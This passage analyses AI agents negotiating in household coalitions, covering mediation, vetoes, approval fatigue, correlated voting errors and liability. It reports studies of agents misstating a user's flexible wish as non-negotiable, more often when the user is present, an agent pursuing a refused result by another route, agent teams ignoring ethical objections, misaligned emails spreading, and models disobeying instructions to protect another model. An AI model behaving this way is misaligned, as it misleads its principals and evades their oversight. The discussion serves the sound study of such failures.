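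A mediator is most useful when it can change the proposal. Suppose a soundproof cabinet for the noisy battery costs $280 a year and cuts each nearby household's loss to $50. The other seven households could pay for the cabinet and give each of the three nearby households $77 a year. Each of the ten would then be $27 a year ahead, and the proposal could pass even if it needed a unanimous vote.

The mediator needs accurate reports from the agents to find such a deal. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) compared negotiations with and without the user present. Agents presented a flexible wish as a fixed demand in 17% of runs with the user and 3% without. One user described a figure as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side that the figure was non-negotiable. A mediator that believed this might discard a settlement the user would have welcomed.

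### When members can leave or refuse

A household beside the battery gains nothing by leaving the coalition, because it would still hear the fans. Leaving helps when the harm comes from being a member. Suppose the group is instead considering an electricity contract with cheap power at night and expensive power by day. Seven households would save $100 each, and three that are at home all day would pay $300 more. If those three can leave for free, they lose nothing and the others still save $700 in total. But if the supplier insists on ten customers, the right to leave gives every household a veto over the contract.

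Vetoes also encourage holdouts. Any of the three could demand part of the $100 that the lane gains from the quieter battery, and one of the seven might refuse to help pay the compensation. The group could limit vetoes to decisions that cost a member more than $250 a year. That would stop the noisy battery and allow the quieter one, but somebody would have to measure the loss.

A coalition could sensibly decide small matters by majority and require compensation for larger losses. Changes to the rules should need everyone's consent, because otherwise the seven could vote to abolish compensation and then vote for the noisy battery.

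### What members need to know and do

These protections do little for a household that does not know what its agent has agreed to. An agent could truthfully report that the battery will save the lane $700 a year without mentioning what a family next to the site would lose. Before a household approves a deal, its agent should state what the household would gain, the most it could lose and how it could get out.

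Members also need a way to complain. Van Loo, in *Consumer Agents*, explains that US law lets customers dispute a credit card charge. The card company must investigate and may withhold the seller's payment in the meantime. A coalition could similarly hold a disputed contribution in escrow while an outsider reviews the agents' records. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) gives examples of what the reviewer could check, such as whether an agent asked before exceeding its authority and whether it reported offers truthfully. The benchmark does not treat reaching an agreement as proof of good service, because an agent should sometimes return without a deal.

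### What people approve when agents ask

Few people would have time to answer properly if their agents asked them before every step. Suppose a household belongs to five coalitions that each send 20 proposals a day. At 33 seconds per proposal, the household would spend 55 minutes a day on approvals.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) compared displays for reviewing an agent's requests and measured how long people took with them. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one example, the agent asks to send a file to an approved auditor. The user has allowed it to share only summary totals, but several steps earlier the agent had copied raw invoice data into the file.

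With an ordinary approval prompt, people took 16 seconds and approved 55% of the forbidden requests. With a full log of the agent's actions and the user's original instructions, they approved 32.5%. When a display used the same facts to explain the combined effect of the agent's steps, they approved 24.2%, though the improvement over the log could be due to chance.

In a coalition, the steps may also be split among different agents. One agent gives an installer the family's address, another circulates the installation date, and a third explains that the family will be away that week. Each message seems harmless, but a burglar who saw all three would know where the family lives and when the house will be empty. No household would see all three messages on its own approval screen.

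People can instead set rules in advance, but *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found that this did not make them safer. In the study, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Some participants decided on each action themselves, some left the decisions to a model, and others set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

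The people who wrote rules blocked 20 percentage points less of the unwanted activity than those who approved each action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left those decisions until the agent asked, and then they mostly said yes. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, 133 had a participant's approval. The three arrangements differed in several ways, so the study cannot show exactly why the rules did worse.

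More approval requests may make people less careful. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and Perplexity regard approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. But the same document cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users interrupt their agents more often, even though they also approve more actions automatically. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats attention as limited and argues that a reviewer who gets five requests may catch an attack that a reviewer who gets 300 would approve. This result comes from a model of fatigue, not a study of people.

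Principals can reasonably approve small, reversible steps in advance, such as comparing installers, proposing dates or spending up to $200 a month. The spending limit should apply to the total, because twenty payments of $50 add up to $1,000. A household should never approve in advance the sale of its home, unlimited debt or the release of medical records, because it could not undo them. It should also make a new decision before giving up its right to leave the coalition or complain, since it might need that right to correct a bad decision.

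A veto window of a few days would be enough for an ordinary battery order, but for these more serious decisions, silence should count as refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) similarly suggests extra confirmation for requests that are hard to reverse. One person interviewed for that study had refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route. A refusal should therefore rule out the result the principal objected to, whichever member's agent pursues it.

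### How faithful agents form an unfaithful group

A coalition can fail its members even if every agent is loyal. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained two models as simulated drivers, one on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an ambulance and the other on the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Each followed its own rule correctly, but together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with two of 40 for models without this training.

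Agents built on the same model may also make the same mistakes. Suppose five agents must all approve a contract, and each would wrongly approve a quarter of bad contracts. If their mistakes are independent, all five will approve about one bad contract in a thousand. If they always err together, they will approve one in four, the same as a single agent would.

In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on tasks such as fact-checking and code review. When they asked the same model several times, the median correlation between its errors was 1.00, so the copies voted almost identically. Open models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6. By Li and Hai's formula, if each agent is right 80% of the time and errors have that correlation, a majority vote would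 be wrong about 14% of the time even with an unlimited number of agents.

*Odds Law* (2026) gives a simple way to estimate how many independent voters a group is worth:

effective number of voters = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*γ*),

where *n* is the number of members and *γ* is the correlation between their votes. At a correlation of just 0.1, a thousand members are worth about ten.

Using different models does not always prevent shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong answer. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but it was often outvoted.

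Discussion can make agents even less independent. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), Batra, Thukral and colleagues had three copies of a small model debate questions and compared them with copies that reconsidered their answers alone. Debate slightly improved accuracy over an initial vote, but the copies that debated agreed unanimously on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often than the copies that worked alone. In longer debates, the three copies ended up worth roughly one independent voter. Many agents that changed their minds had settled on the new answer before writing any reasoning of their own. In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), agents ended up agreeing unanimously on a wrong answer to 23.9% of the questions they had initially disagreed about.

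Agents do not always give in to the group. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models that reliably solved their tasks went along with a mistaken group less often than people did in a classic experiment. But each model conformed most on the tasks it found hardest, which is when a group most needs an independent opinion. A coalition should therefore collect its agents' judgments before they talk to each other, and treat later agreement as weaker evidence.

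Groups of agents can neglect ethical limits as well as facts. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave business problems to single Claude agents and to teams built on the same model. The teams met the business goals better but behaved less ethically. Human raters gave the teams' consulting proposals 0.38 for ethics on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 for the single agents'.

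The records suggest two reasons. Managers divided the work into narrow tasks, so agents working on financial projections or web searches did not consider the ethics of the whole plan. Other agents objected, but their colleagues ignored them and left them out of later emails. Adding reviewers did not eliminate the gap, because they tended to approve work without checking it properly.

The difference nearly disappeared with a newer Claude model in two of the three settings and was mostly absent in GPT models, so it is not inevitable. Each team also shared a single goal, whereas an objecting agent in a coalition has its own principal to defend. Such an agent may be harder to silence if the rules prevent the others from deciding without it.

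Small compromises can also add up to a result far from what the principal wanted. Suppose a family wants the battery's fans off by 10 p.m. Its agent accepts 10.30 to win over one neighbour, 11 to satisfy the installer, and then 11.30 and midnight in later rounds. Each concession is only half an hour, but the family ends up with two more hours of noise. The agent should compare every draft with the original mandate rather than the previous draft.

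Agents may also distort their principals' wishes as they pass them on. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. The share of factual questions it could answer correctly from the text fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Newer models probably lose less, and a coalition can avoid much of the risk by attaching each principal's own words to every draft.

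Bad conduct can spread between agents. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), agents acting for separate principals traded by email, and a classifier labeled 12.6% of their emails misaligned. The odds that an agent would send such an email were 1.65 times as high after it had received one. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found that models sometimes disobey instructions in order to protect another model, even though nobody has asked them to protect it.

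### Who pays for the damage

Suppose all ten households own batteries, and their agents agree to charge them at midnight, when electricity becomes cheap. The lane's transformer can handle only eight batteries at once, so it burns out, and a nearby shop loses $100,000 of frozen food. The shop cannot sue the agents, because the law does not treat them as persons. It could try to recover the money from the households, the company that provided the agents or the coalition itself.

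Agency law is the natural starting point for the households. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that an agent's acts bind its principal when they fall within the agent's actual or apparent authority. Apparent authority covers what an outsider could reasonably believe the principal had allowed. If a household tells its agent to spend at most $8,000 but tells the installer only that the agent may buy a battery, a court might hold the household to a $9,000 order.

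These rules fit contracts better than accidents. Each household can say that the transformer would have failed even without its own battery, since the other nine were still too many. English law has a possible answer in a principle called material contribution to damage, which can apply when several wrongdoers cause harm together but no single one was essential. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group of legal experts, discusses the principle in its 2026 statement on liability for AI harms, according to Shoosmiths' *New tech old law part 2*. Courts have mostly used it in cases about industrial disease and medical negligence.

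Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) reports the taskforce's general view that existing English law can deal with harm from AI. But *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that, for harm involving several AI agents, the taskforce's statement does not settle how a contract that divides the risk in advance would interact with the ordinary law of negligence and agency.

American law distinguishes people who act together from people who merely act at the same time. *Acting with AI* (2026) cites a rule that makes a person liable for harm caused under a common design, or for substantially helping someone else breach a duty. The rule would apply more naturally to households whose agents had agreed to act at midnight than to ten strangers whose agents had each found the cheap rate.

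The provider may be responsible if its software was defective. A revised EU directive, which member states must put into national law by December 2026, makes producers strictly liable for defective software, so the victim need not prove carelessness. The directive also covers defects that arise when a system learns after release. But if each agent worked as designed and only the combination caused harm, the shop may struggle to identify a defective product.

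The next problem is how to divide the bill. Under joint and several liability, the shop can collect the full $100,000 from any one household, which must then recover the others' shares. Hammond and colleagues think this doctrine could help with harm from several agents, once it is clear who is responsible for each one. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) describes Lior's proposal to combine strict liability with joint responsibility for developers and the organisations that deploy agents. The paper criticises such work for relying on common law and neglecting other legal traditions. A practical objection to joint and several liability is that few families would risk a $100,000 bill to save $100 a year.

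If each household owed only its own tenth and three could not pay, the shop would lose $30,000. The coalition could instead become a legal entity. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests corporate law as a model for holding groups of agents responsible, because it makes the firm liable instead of its individual employees. But if the coalition had only $20,000, the shop would lose $80,000 and the members would owe nothing.

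Compulsory insurance could protect both sides. If such an accident happened once in 500 years on an average lane, the expected cost would be $200 a year, or $20 per household, plus the insurer's costs. Shared models make the risk harder to insure, because a faulty update could make agents on thousands of lanes charge at once, and the insurer would face all the claims in one night. Insurance might also make members less careful, unless the insurer required safeguards such as a limit on simultaneous charging.

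Registration would at least tell the shop which households belonged to the group. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes registers and contracts that set out the parties' rights in advance, but acknowledges that contracts between members may not cover harm to a stranger. A register would help less in the situation *Operational Agency* (2026) describes, where an agent picks up a harmful strategy from thousands of others and nobody can trace it to one principal's choices. Registration would also burden three neighbours who just want to share a delivery, so it makes more sense for large or long-lasting coalitions.

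A reasonable arrangement would have the group's insurer pay the shop first and then recover the money from the provider if its model was at fault, or from a member that had deliberately broken the rules. This would work only if the agents kept reliable records of who proposed and approved the plan.

The coalition would still have to decide whether members who had voted against charging at midnight shared the liability. If they did, they would need a chance to leave before the plan took effect. If they did not, every household would have a reason to vote against risky plans that it expected to pass, because it would get the cheap electricity without the liability.
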